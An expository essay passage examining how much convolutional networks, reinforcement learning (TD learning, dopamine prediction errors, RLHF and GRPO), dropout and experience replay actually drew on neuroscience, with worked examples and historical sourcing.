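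No such recordings supported Fukushima's assumption that cells share input weights. He divided each layer into 24 "planes" and gave all the S-cells in a plane the same weights, shifted to different positions. During learning, the network selects S-cells that respond strongly to a pattern and strengthens their active inputs, much as Hebb had proposed. It then makes the same change to every other cell in the plane. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses develop this way, or what mechanism would allow it. He offered indirect evidence from fish and amphibians. When surgeons remove half of the midbrain's visual area in one of these animals, fibres from the retina regrow into an orderly, compressed map on the remaining half.

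The neocognitron learned from unlabeled patterns. After 20 presentations of each digit from 0 to 4, a different final C-cell responded to each digit, even when Fukushima moved or distorted it. The network could also learn all ten digits, but small changes in its settings or in how he presented the patterns could disrupt the learning. He suspected that it needed more planes, but his computer didn't have enough memory to simulate them.

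### One filter at 576 positions

The modern name for a plane of identical, shifted units is a feature map, and the set of weights they share is a filter. Computing a feature map means sliding the filter over the image and taking a weighted sum at each position, an operation that signal processing calls convolution. For a 5×5 filter,

$$a_{i,j} = f\left(\sum_{u=0}^{4}\sum_{v=0}^{4} w_{u,v}\, x_{i+u,\,j+v} + b\right)$$

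where $x$ is the image, $w$ the filter, and $i$ and $j$ give the position. The weights carry no $i$ or $j$, which is what it means for all positions to share them.

A filter with weights −1 and 1 responds where dark changes to light. Applied to the row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, it outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so the response moves with the edge. Pooling then removes some of the information about position, since averaging non-overlapping pairs of outputs gives 0, 0.5, 0 in both cases. A further shift of one pixel would move the response into the next pair, so a single pooling step tolerates only small movements.

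Sharing also saves many weights. A 5×5 filter fits into a 28×28 image at 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so one feature map has 576 units.

| How the 576 units connect to the image | Weights, without biases |
|---|---|
| All share one 5×5 filter | 25 |
| Each has its own 5×5 filter | 576 × 25 = 14,400 |
| Each connects to all 784 pixels | 576 × 784 = 451,584 |

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read handwritten zip codes from US mail. Each map in its first layer had 24 by 24 units and took its input from an image of 28 by 28 pixels. If every unit in one map had been connected to every pixel, that map would have had about 450,000 weights, or about 46 for each of the 9,840 digits in the training set. The team wrote that a fully connected network would have far too many parameters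 to work correctly on new digits.

Their network has four feature maps in its first layer, each with 25 shared weights and a shared bias. The next layer averages every 2×2 block of a map. The network then has another layer of feature maps, another averaging layer, and ten output units, one for each digit. It has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters.

Le Cun and colleagues' network differed from the neocognitron mainly in its training. They used backpropagation, so the error at the output shaped every filter, whereas Fukushima's filters had formed without any information about the right answer. Backpropagation handles shared weights easily. The slope for a weight used at 576 positions is the sum of the slopes at those positions, and one update changes every copy. The trained network misread 3.4% of test digits. When it rejected 9% of the handwritten ones, its error rate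 on the rest fell to 1%. By the time of *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), a commercial system built around a later convolutional network was reading millions of bank cheques.

The 1989 paper justifies almost all its design choices on engineering grounds. Local connections help because combining local features is a well-known way to recognise shapes. Weights can be shared because a feature detector that is useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in others. Le Cun and colleagues cite a chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams for this technique. Averaging helps because it makes slight distortions matter less. A companion paper, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), describes such choices as "constraints from the task domain". Neuroscience appears only indirectly. The team call the alternation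 of layers "reminiscent" of Fukushima's neocognitron, and they cite him but not Hubel and Wiesel. LeCun did credit the two physiologists elsewhere, in lecture slides that call pooling "an old idea" and trace it to their 1962 paper (LeCun, 2010).

### Gershman's objection

Gershman argues that this famous example of influence is weaker than it looks. The receptive fields in the 1959 paper varied in shape and ranged from about 4° to 10° in total size, so a network made of identical shifted copies of one receptive field contradicts the data that supposedly inspired it. This simplification was important because using identical copies made the networks practical.

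The numbers in the table above make the second half of the argument hard to dispute. The first half needs more care, because variety among 45 cells doesn't by itself rule out shifted copies. A neocognitron also contains many different filters, so an electrode that sampled its S-cells at random would record fields of many shapes. The better evidence is in the 1962 paper, where Hubel and Wiesel report that fields tend to grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze, and that they differ in size even at a single location. A filter that keeps the same size across the whole image conflicts with the first finding.

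Yet the same paper contains something close to shifted copies. In Hubel and Wiesel's proposed wiring, the simple cells that feed one complex cell have the same orientation and the same arrangement of regions, but differ in position. They also describe the cortex as covering each small part of the visual field once for each orientation. Fukushima took a pattern they had proposed within one complex cell's field, made the copies exact, and extended it over the entire image. He may have got the idea from physiology, but he had no physiological grounds for taking it that far.

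Every abstraction leaves out detail, so an idea can be simplified and still be borrowed. McCulloch and Pitts ignored most of what was known about nerve cells, and their unit still counts as a borrowing. Small receptive fields, a hierarchy and pooling count too, because all three were in the physiology papers before anyone built them into a network. The same argument doesn't cover weight sharing, because there the engineers added a constraint that no one had observed and that, as Fukushima said, had no known biological mechanism.

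| Part of the design | Contribution from the recordings | Contribution from engineering | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small receptive fields | Direct measurements | An independent case for local features | Direct borrowing |
| Alternating detection and pooling | Two observed cell types and a hypothesis linking them | Simple averaging in place of C-cells | Direct borrowing, through Fukushima |
| One filter for the whole image | A hypothesis about staggered, similar cells | Exact copies everywhere, and the saving in weights | Loose inspiration at most |
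| Training by backpropagation | None | The whole method | No borrowing |

Le Cun and colleagues' reasons would justify the first two rows even without the recordings from cats. That makes neuroscience less essential to the design, but it still influenced the design historically, since Fukushima had published the architecture nine years earlier and they knew his work. Grimaldi (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, similarly holds that Hubel and Wiesel influenced convolutional networks, but so did advances in signal processing and gradient-based optimisation.

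### Pooling and normalization in AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, described AlexNet, the network that made convolution dominant. In that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Two of its operations, max pooling and local response normalization, often appear on lists of what AI took from the cortex. Local response normalization reduces a unit's activation when certain other units are also active. Hassabis and colleagues write that recordings of simple and complex cells directly inspired both operations, and cite Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper.

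The claim about pooling is broadly right, but it cites the wrong paper. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel had not yet sorted cells into simple and complex, and said only that they were still studying units "with more complex properties". Their pooling scheme dates from 1962, and it doesn't specify a maximum. Fukushima's C-cells use a weighted sum that levels off, which comes close to a maximum, and Le Cun and colleagues used an average. So the general idea of pooling came from cortex, but the choice of a maximum came later. The Transmitter's essay instead links pooling to lateral inhibition. This has some basis, because Fukushima's C-cells also receive lateral inhibition, but that is a separate mechanism and doesn't make the cells tolerant of shifts.

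The claim about normalization is weaker. In AlexNet, the activation $a_i$ of filter $i$ at some position in the image becomes

$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\left(2 + 10^{-4}\sum_j a_j^2\right)^{0.75}}$$

where the sum covers the filter itself and the two filters on either side of it in the list, all at the same position. An activation of 100 falls to about 44 if those neighbours are silent, and to about 30 if two of them are also at 100. Krizhevsky and colleagues do say that this implements a form of lateral inhibition inspired by real neurons. They cite no physiology for it, though, and they chose the constants by testing which values worked best on held-out images. The neighbours aren't neighbours in any anatomical sense either, as the order of the filters is arbitrary.

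The formula does not follow from the 1959 recordings either. Hubel and Wiesel described excitatory and inhibitory regions that cancel each other, which is closer to subtraction than to division. The neocognitron is a nearer precedent because its inhibition does work by division. But Fukushima's reason for basing the inhibitory signal on the root mean square of the inputs was mathematical. It helped the network measure how similar two patterns were.

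AlexNet's normalization was therefore loosely inspired by neuroscience. It lowered the network's error by one to two percentage points. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found that it used more memory and time without improving their deeper networks, and designers soon dropped it. The normalization in today's transformers has a different history.

### Convolution after transformers

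Convolutional networks stopped being the only leading approach to computer vision after Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues published *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* in 2020. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, like a fragment of a word in a language model. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million. The built-in assumptions of a convolutional network are most valuable when data are scarce, because a network with enough examples can learn the same regularities from the data.

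Convolutional networks are still useful where computing power is limited. For *DINOv3* (2025), Oriane Siméoni and colleagues at Meta trained a transformer with nearly seven billion parameters on about 1.7 billion images, then used it to train a family of smaller networks. Some of these were convolutional, for devices that can't run a large transformer.

The standard vision transformer keeps weight sharing from convolutional networks. It multiplies every patch by the same set of weights, which is equivalent to a convolution whose filter moves one whole patch at a time. It has no pooling between its blocks, and its receptive fields don't widen step by step, because attention lets any patch exchange information with any other from the first block onwards. It therefore drops most of what Fukushima took from Hubel and Wiesel, and the weight sharing it keeps is the part with the weakest basis in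 their recordings. Some later transformers, such as Swin (2021), brought back local windows and a hierarchy.

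## Reinforcement learning, animal conditioning and dopamine

A convolutional network learns from images that people have labelled with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives only a number, the reward, that scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring actions more common. The main ideas behind this method came from experiments on animal behaviour and from the mathematics of control. When discussing brain-inspired AI, people often link the method to dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release when something unexpectedly good happens, but the key findings about dopamine came later.

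### Conditioning and surprise

According to the 1911 version of Thorndike's law of effect, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a given situation if satisfaction followed it there, and less likely if discomfort did. Ivan Pavlov instead studied how animals learn to expect an event. His dogs heard a signal before each meal and began to salivate at the signal, although nothing they did affected whether food came.

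Computer scientists took up Thorndike's idea early. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, quotes a 1948 report in which Alan Turing sketched a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". The machine would choose at random where it had no rule, cancel those choices after a pain signal and keep them after a pleasure signal. But when Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton reviewed the history of machine learning in the late 1970s, they found that most researchers who spoke of trial and error had not been studying this kind of learning. Widrow and Hoff, for example, compared their procedure to a boss who looks for a better worker by trial and error, yet Adaline's operator had to know the correct output. The error between the actual and correct outputs shows which way to adjust the output, whereas a reward shows only how good the output was, so the agent has to try alternatives to find out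 whether another would have been better. Reinforcement learning therefore took from psychology a problem that the error-correcting rules did not address.

Psychologists also had a formula for learning what to expect. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. After each trial, every cue that was present changes its strength by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha\left(r - \sum_j V_j\right)$$

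where $r$ is the size of the reward, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and the sum covers all the cues present. This explains an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the light and a sound together before the food. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound. In the formula, the light's strength is already 1 and the reward is 1, so the difference is zero and the sound gains no strength.

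Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981 that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is the Widrow–Hoff rule in different notation. Psychologists and engineers had arrived at it independently, twelve years apart. The rule compares one total prediction with one outcome per trial, so it ignores the order of events within the trial.

### Bellman's values

Control theorists had a way to deal with order. In the 1950s the applied mathematician Richard Bellman studied sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the options that follow. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, gives every state (every situation the system can be in) a value, which is the total reward to expect from there on. The values have to satisfy

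$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward received on leaving state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A computer can find the values by working backwards from the end of the sequence.

This requires knowing the probability of every possible transition, and usually many passes over all the states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Barto recalls a rough calculation that one pass would have taken the fastest computers of the early 1990s over 1,000 years. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon (1992) avoided the problem by playing more than a million games against itself and updating its predictions only for positions that came up. It played nearly as well as the world's best players.

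### The temporal-difference error

TD-Gammon used temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates Bellman's values from experience. After each step, the agent compares its previous prediction with the reward it has just received plus its new prediction, and moves the previous prediction part of the way towards that total:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

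The difference $\delta$ is the TD error. When the values satisfy Bellman's equation, it averages zero.

Suppose a light comes on and, after a delay, an animal receives juice worth 1. Let the light and the delay be two states with starting values of 0, and set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\gamma$ to 1. On the first trial, the delay has no value yet, so the error at the light is 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the delay's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the delay is already worth 0.5 when the light comes on, so the error at the light is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.25.

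| Trial | Error at the light | Light's new value | Error at the juice | Delay's new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

Both values approach 1. The prediction moves back from the juice to the delay and then to the light, as in Bellman's backward calculation, but the animal always experiences events in their normal order.

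The same mechanism explains second-order conditioning, which Pavlov had observed. Once the light reliably predicts juice, the experimenter plays a tone before the light and gives no juice. Animals begin to respond to the tone. The Rescorla–Wagner rule wrongly predicts that the tone's strength falls from 0 to −0.5, because the total prediction is 1 (all from the light) and the reward is 0, so the error is −1. With TD learning, the step from the tone to the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the tone's value rises to 0.5. The missing juice also lowers the value of the delay in the same trial. Over further trials this loss spreads back to the light and then to the tone, so the tone's value doesn't last.

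### What Sutton and Barto took from animals

Sutton's first degree was in psychology. In *A Rewarding Line of Work*, published in Communications of the ACM, he recalls searching Stanford's library for work on machine intelligence. He found mostly pattern recognition, but he "knew from psychology that animals do very different things". The exception was the work of Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist who proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that adjusts its synapses to gain a local equivalent of pleasure and avoid a local equivalent of pain. The Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts to assess this idea, and Barto and then Sutton joined it. Their research therefore began with a hypothesis about neurons, but nobody had observed such neurons, and the hypothesis was essentially Thorndike's law applied to a single cell.

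Psychology's influence is more specific. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Barto describes the TD algorithm as "based on animal learning theory, where predictors of reward act as reward themselves", which is the principle behind second-order conditioning. Hassabis and colleagues also highlight second-order conditioning, and call the development of TD methods "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning.

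Gershman accepts that studies of animal learning inspired TD learning, "but only in a fairly weak sense". Gershman compares two of Sutton and Barto's publications on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990. Both draw on largely the same experiments, but only the later one uses the TD algorithm. Gershman reasons that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto would have found the algorithm in 1981. Instead, they spent the years between working out what problem a reward-seeking agent has to solve, and the solution then improved their models of animals.

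The dates are less clear-cut than this suggests. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) lists the 1981 paper among those that had already proposed TD methods as models of conditioning. The 1981 model changed connections according to the difference between a unit's present output and its previous one, so it already learned from successive predictions. But it did not clearly state what the unit should predict. The later version predicts the discounted sum of future rewards. Sutton credits Ian Witten with first proposing, in 1977, to update predictions of such a sum from this sort of difference. Witten was working on an adaptive controller, not a model of conditioning.

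Sutton's 1988 paper also shows how little of the theory depends on animals. Its main example is a weather forecaster who on Monday gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. A conventional method waits until Saturday to correct both forecasts, while a TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available. The two methods are closely related because a forecast's final error is the sum of the changes that follow it. If it rains on Saturday, Monday's error of 50 points is the sum of two 25-point changes, from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 100%. Sutton used this identity to derive a TD method that makes exactly the same total weight changes as the Widrow–Hoff rule but needs less memory, and then derived a wider family of methods. He proved that one of them converges on the correct predictions under certain conditions. He discusses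 conditioning in a paragraph at the end, where he suggests that animals may be using a TD method.

The paper also shows why citations can mislead. Sutton writes that TD methods "borrow" their key idea from Arthur Samuel, whose 1959 checkers program adjusted its score for each position towards the score of a later one, but Barto says that he and Sutton did not fully appreciate the connection at first. Samuel's work matters here mainly as evidence that an engineer could reach the idea without studying animals. Barto has also found no publication in which Samuel or Bellman cited the other, which shows how separate the fields were.

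The link to control theory became explicit in 1989, when Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action in each state. On Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* page, Watkins recalls imagining a small animal living inside one of Bellman's decision problems without knowing the problem's structure. He realised that the animal's learning could be seen as dynamic programming done a little at a time. The animal gave him a way to pose the problem, but the mathematics came from Bellman.

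The idea of using a prediction of reward as a reward came directly from psychology. Sutton and Barto worked with the relevant experiments, the dates are consistent with this, and the algorithm reproduces the effect in detail. Gershman therefore understates psychology's influence, but is right that the data did not supply the algorithm's final form. The definition of value came from control theory, and neurobiology provided at most loose inspiration, through Klopf. "Inextricably intertwined" fairly describes reinforcement learning's link with behavioural research, but not any link with the study of neurons.

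### Dopamine as a prediction error

The strongest evidence about neurons came from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in the late 1980s and the 1990s. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews experiments that used electrodes to record single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

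The TD error fits much better than a signal for reward itself, which would have continued to appear when the juice arrived. In the worked example, the error when the juice arrives starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. A trained monkey can't tell when the next light will come, so its prediction jumps from about 0 to 1 when the light appears, giving an error of 1. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

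Schultz and colleagues built a TD model of a task in which a single cue came 20 time steps before a reward, and its error signal matched the neurons' activity over the course of learning. The model gave the cue a separate weight for every moment after its onset, though they acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of a stimulus over such intervals. The neurons' responses also did not match reward errors perfectly. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed the responses, and new stimuli that caught the monkey's attention could also activate them for a few presentations.

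The two fields converged, and influence ran from engineering to neuroscience. Researchers who already knew the TD algorithm recognised it in recordings of dopamine neurons. Barto says that he and his colleagues had developed it "in total absence of any knowledge" of how those neurons behave. Schultz and colleagues likewise write that behavioural data inspired the algorithm, so Zador and colleagues reverse the history when they cite that paper as a source of reinforcement learning. Neuroscientists did not immediately accept the link between the algorithm and dopamine. Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected an earlier paper on it seven times before the paper appeared in 1996.

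### From one prediction to many

A standard TD method learns the average future reward, so it gives the same value to a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind trained agents to predict the whole distribution of future rewards instead, an approach they called distributional reinforcement learning. This improved the agents' play on Atari video games.

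One way to learn a distribution is to give many predictors different learning rates for good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A predictor with rate $\alpha^+$ for positive errors and $\alpha^-$ for negative ones stops changing on average when

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha^+(1 - V) = \tfrac12\,\alpha^- V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{\alpha^+}{\alpha^+ + \alpha^-}$$

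With equal learning rates for good and bad surprises, $V$ settles at the average, 0.5. A predictor that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones settles at 0.75, and one with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. Many predictors with different biases together describe the spread of rewards as well as the average.

*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney et al., 2020) looked for this pattern in existing recordings of dopamine neurons in mice, made by Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Some neurons switched from a dip to a burst at small amounts and others only at large ones, whereas all of them should have switched at about the same amount if they used the same prediction. Neurons that switched at larger amounts also tended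 to respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires. In another task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Some neurons responded to the 50% odour almost as they did to the 90% odour, and others almost as they did to the 10% odour. Dabney and colleagues could also estimate the actual distribution of water amounts from the neurons' responses.

Several of the researchers worked for the company that had developed the algorithm, and neurons can differ for many reasons unrelated to it. But the correlation between switching point and steepness is harder to explain as random variation. The 1997 review had called dopamine neurons' responses "relatively homogeneous", and in 2016 Neir Eshel and colleagues in Uchida's laboratory concluded that the neurons share a common response function. Researchers saw the differences as part of a code only after engineers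 had given them a reason to look, much as one would expect from Lettvin's argument.

### Disputes about the dopamine signal

Recordings of dopamine neurons show what signal they send, but not how the brain computes it. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes an attempt by Uchida's team to find out. The team trained mice with an odour followed by a pulse of light that directly activated the fibres of dopamine neurons. The light replaced the usual drop of water, which would have stimulated many other parts of the brain. As the mice learned, cells called D1 medium spiny neurons became more active in response to the odour. These cells are in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine, and they send signals back to the dopamine neurons.

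When the team stimulated the D1 cells, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet. If D1 activity represents the current prediction, a quick boost followed by a delayed reduction roughly subtracts the previous prediction from the new one. This gives the $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$ part of the TD error, and the relative strengths of the boost and the reduction would act as the discount factor. The same responses appeared in untrained mice, so the wiring seems to be in place before learning.

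The study does not settle whether dopamine signals a TD error. Vijay Namboodiri, who developed a rival model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), told Mesa that the study doesn't completely rule his model out. In ANCCR, an animal that receives something important looks back for events that could have caused it, and dopamine signals whether an event has such a causal link. Huijeong Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues published evidence for this in 2022. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times. Under a prediction-error model, dopamine responses should shrink or stay flat as the mice come to expect occasional rewards, but the responses grew. In 2023 Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman proposed another alternative, in which dopamine sets how fast an animal learns from its actions instead of carrying the error.

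The new circuit is good evidence that mouse brains can compute something like a TD error. Its role in behaviour is less certain. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham told Mesa that the team measured facial expressions and did not show that stimulating the circuit changes the animals' choices. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine. None of this affects the engineering, because TD-Gammon worked before anyone had compared its algorithm with dopamine.

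### Rewards for language models

DeepMind's 2015 Atari player combined Q-learning with a deep convolutional network and experience replay, the reuse of stored past experience. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a language model, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They asked people to rank alternative answers, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

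For the last step they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017. A second network, called the value network or critic, predicts the final score from a partly written answer, and PPO computes TD errors from these predictions. If the predicted score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a token, and no reward has arrived yet, the TD error is 0.3 with $\gamma$ at 1. PPO combines these errors over the following tokens to decide how strongly to encourage each choice. The TD error has much the same role here as in the work on games.

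Many of the methods that developers have used in 2025 and 2026 train no value network. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). DeepSeek used it in 2025 to train its reasoning model R1, largely with rewards that a program could check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others:

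$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets a score $A$ of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answer more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

This approach saves the memory and computation of a critic, which may be as large as the language model. It also avoids judging half-finished reasoning, which is difficult when the only reward comes at the end. However, all the tokens in an answer get the same credit, including those in useless steps on the way to a correct result. TD learning was designed to solve this problem of assigning credit over time. Developers compensate by sampling many answers, so that helpful steps turn up more often in the successful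 ones.

Some methods still use value networks. In 2025 a team at ByteDance published VAPO, a method that trains one, and reported a score of 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DAPO, an earlier ByteDance method without a value network, had reached 50 with the same starting model. Leading American companies publish few details of their training, so outsiders cannot tell how common each approach is in the most capable models.

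All these methods still use scored trial and error and compare a reward with what was expected. In GRPO, the expected reward is the group's average. Its error covers the whole answer at once, so it resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule more than TD learning. This is only a resemblance, because the formula comes from a standard statistical technique for reducing noise in estimates of a slope. Methods with a critic also keep Bellman's values and the TD error. None of these algorithms depends on findings about dopamine. In the interview with Communications of the ACM, Sutton says that one can regard reinforcement learning as a collection of tools instead of a model of the mind, and that language models use those tools.

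A language model trained without a critic may still learn to estimate how well its answer is going. Researchers have reported "dopamine neurons" in such models, but nothing in the training algorithm guarantees that these will form, so the evidence for them has to come from the models' activations.

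## Dropout, replay, attention and normalization

Several other standard techniques are said to have been inspired by the brain. Hassabis and colleagues argue that neuroscience has influenced recent AI work in many cases, though they grant that recent papers give the impression that the field has drifted away from it. Their four examples are attention, episodic memory, working memory and continual learning, and they mention dropout elsewhere in the review. The first papers on these techniques are public, and some of the inventors have also described how they got the idea.

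### Dropout

A large network trained on too few examples learns accidents of those examples and then does badly on new ones, which engineers call overfitting. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off a random selection of units each time the network sees a training example. If $y_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, a unit in the next layer receives

$$z = \sum_j w_j\, r_j\, y_j + b$$

where each $r_j$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Take two inputs of 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4, no bias, and $p$ at 0.5. The sum is then 1, 0.6, 0.4 or 0 with equal probability, and 0.5 on average. After training, all the units stay on and the software multiplies the weights by $p$, so the sum is 0.5 every time. As Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, point out, a network of $n$ units contains $2^n$ of these thinned networks, and the full network approximates the average of their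 predictions.

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout. The best published result for a standard network on the MNIST digits, without extra tricks, was 160 test errors. Dropping half the hidden units cut this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the pixels cut it to about 110. The first-layer features also became simpler and looked like pen strokes, whereas those of an ordinary network were hard to interpret.

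According to Hassabis and colleagues, dropout was motivated by the randomness of biological neurons, which fire with "Poisson-like statistics", meaning at irregular moments around an average rate. The review cites the 2012 paper for this, but the paper's main text does not discuss irregular firing. It compares dropout with established statistical methods that average many models, and ends by noting an "intriguing similarity" to a theory of why sex evolved. In that theory, sexual reproduction keeps breaking up sets of genes that work well together, which favours genes that are useful in combination with many different genes. Similarly, a unit that can't depend on particular other units has to learn something useful by itself.

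By Srivastava's 2013 master's thesis, *Improving Neural Networks with Dropout*, the similarity had become "a motivation" for the method. The 2014 paper repeats this and adds a second motivation, an analogy with conspiracies in which ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

Hinton gave his own account on Reddit in August 2016, and *드롭아웃을 깨닫게 된 3번의 '아하'* (Choi, 2016) reposted it in full. He recalled three moments of insight. In about 2004 Radford Neal suggested to him that the brain might be big because it learns a large collection of models. Hinton thought this would waste hardware, until he realised that each model could be a subset of the same neurons, which "might explain why randomness in spiking was helpful". Soon afterwards he noticed that his bank kept moving its tellers around, and guessed that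 this made it harder for them to cooperate in fraud. He tried removing random units, but it seemed to work no better than keeping the weights small, and he forgot about it. In 2011, after hearing a talk in Toronto by Christos Papadimitriou, a computer scientist and co-author of the theory about sex, he tried again with his students and it worked.

This account includes a conjecture about the brain's size and suggests that the new idea might explain why neurons fire irregularly. Hinton also argued at the time that machine learning could help explain biology. In the abstract of his talk *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2012), he presents random spikes and sexual reproduction as two biological puzzles on which machine learning casts "new light". In his slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, he argues that noise in the signals would help protect the brain against overfitting. The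 brain needs this protection because it has far more connections than experiences, since a person has about 10¹⁴ synapses but lives for only about 10⁹ seconds.

Hassabis and colleagues have therefore presented an explanation of the brain as the origin of the algorithm. Recollections from twelve years later deserve some caution, but the 2012 paper acknowledges discussions with Neal, and its remark about sex fits the story of the talk. Dropout was loosely inspired by biology, more by evolutionary theory than by neuroscience, and its working details came from statistics.

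### Experience replay

An agent that uses experience replay records the state, action, reward and next state at each step, and later trains on these records again. Hassabis and colleagues call this "directly inspired" by theories of how the brain's memory systems interact. In the best known of these theories, published by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly in 1995, the hippocampus records new events quickly and replays them during sleep or rest, so that the neocortex can absorb them gradually. On this view, the agent's store of records is "a very primitive hippocampus".

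The method is older than the theory. Lin (1991) already used it, under the name experience replay, in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. Lin (1992) gave the reasons in a longer paper, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. Lin's agents had to survive in a simulated world of food, obstacles and moving enemies. Lin argued that using an experience once and throwing it away was wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to obtain. The agents kept their latest 100 "lessons", each running from a starting state to a final one, and replayed them in reverse.

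Replaying experiences in reverse order speeds up TD learning. In the earlier example of a light, a delay and juice, the light gained no value until the second trial. Replaying the first trial backwards raises the delay's value to 0.5 and then the light's to 0.25, so the light gains value from a single trial. Lin compared replay to planning, because a collection of past experiences works as a rough model of the environment. His paper cites no research on the hippocampus.

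DeepMind's papers on Atari games show when the biological justification for replay appeared. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) credits replay to Lin alone and gives three engineering reasons for using it. Each experience can contribute to many updates. Random sampling breaks up the strong correlations between consecutive frames. Mixing old experience with new prevents a feedback loop in which an agent that prefers moving left sees mostly the left side of the screen and then learns mostly from that.

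Two years later, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, called replay a "biologically inspired mechanism" and cited the 1995 theory and a review of hippocampal reactivation alongside Lin. *From Pixels to Actions*, a Google Research post for general readers, called it "neurobiologically inspired". The replay procedure was essentially the same as in 2013. It still sampled at random from a store of recent steps. But the list of authors now included Kumaran and Hassabis, who had both studied the hippocampus as neuroscientists and later wrote the review discussed above. They may have known the theory all along and encouraged the team to use replay, but nothing in the 2013 paper indicates this.

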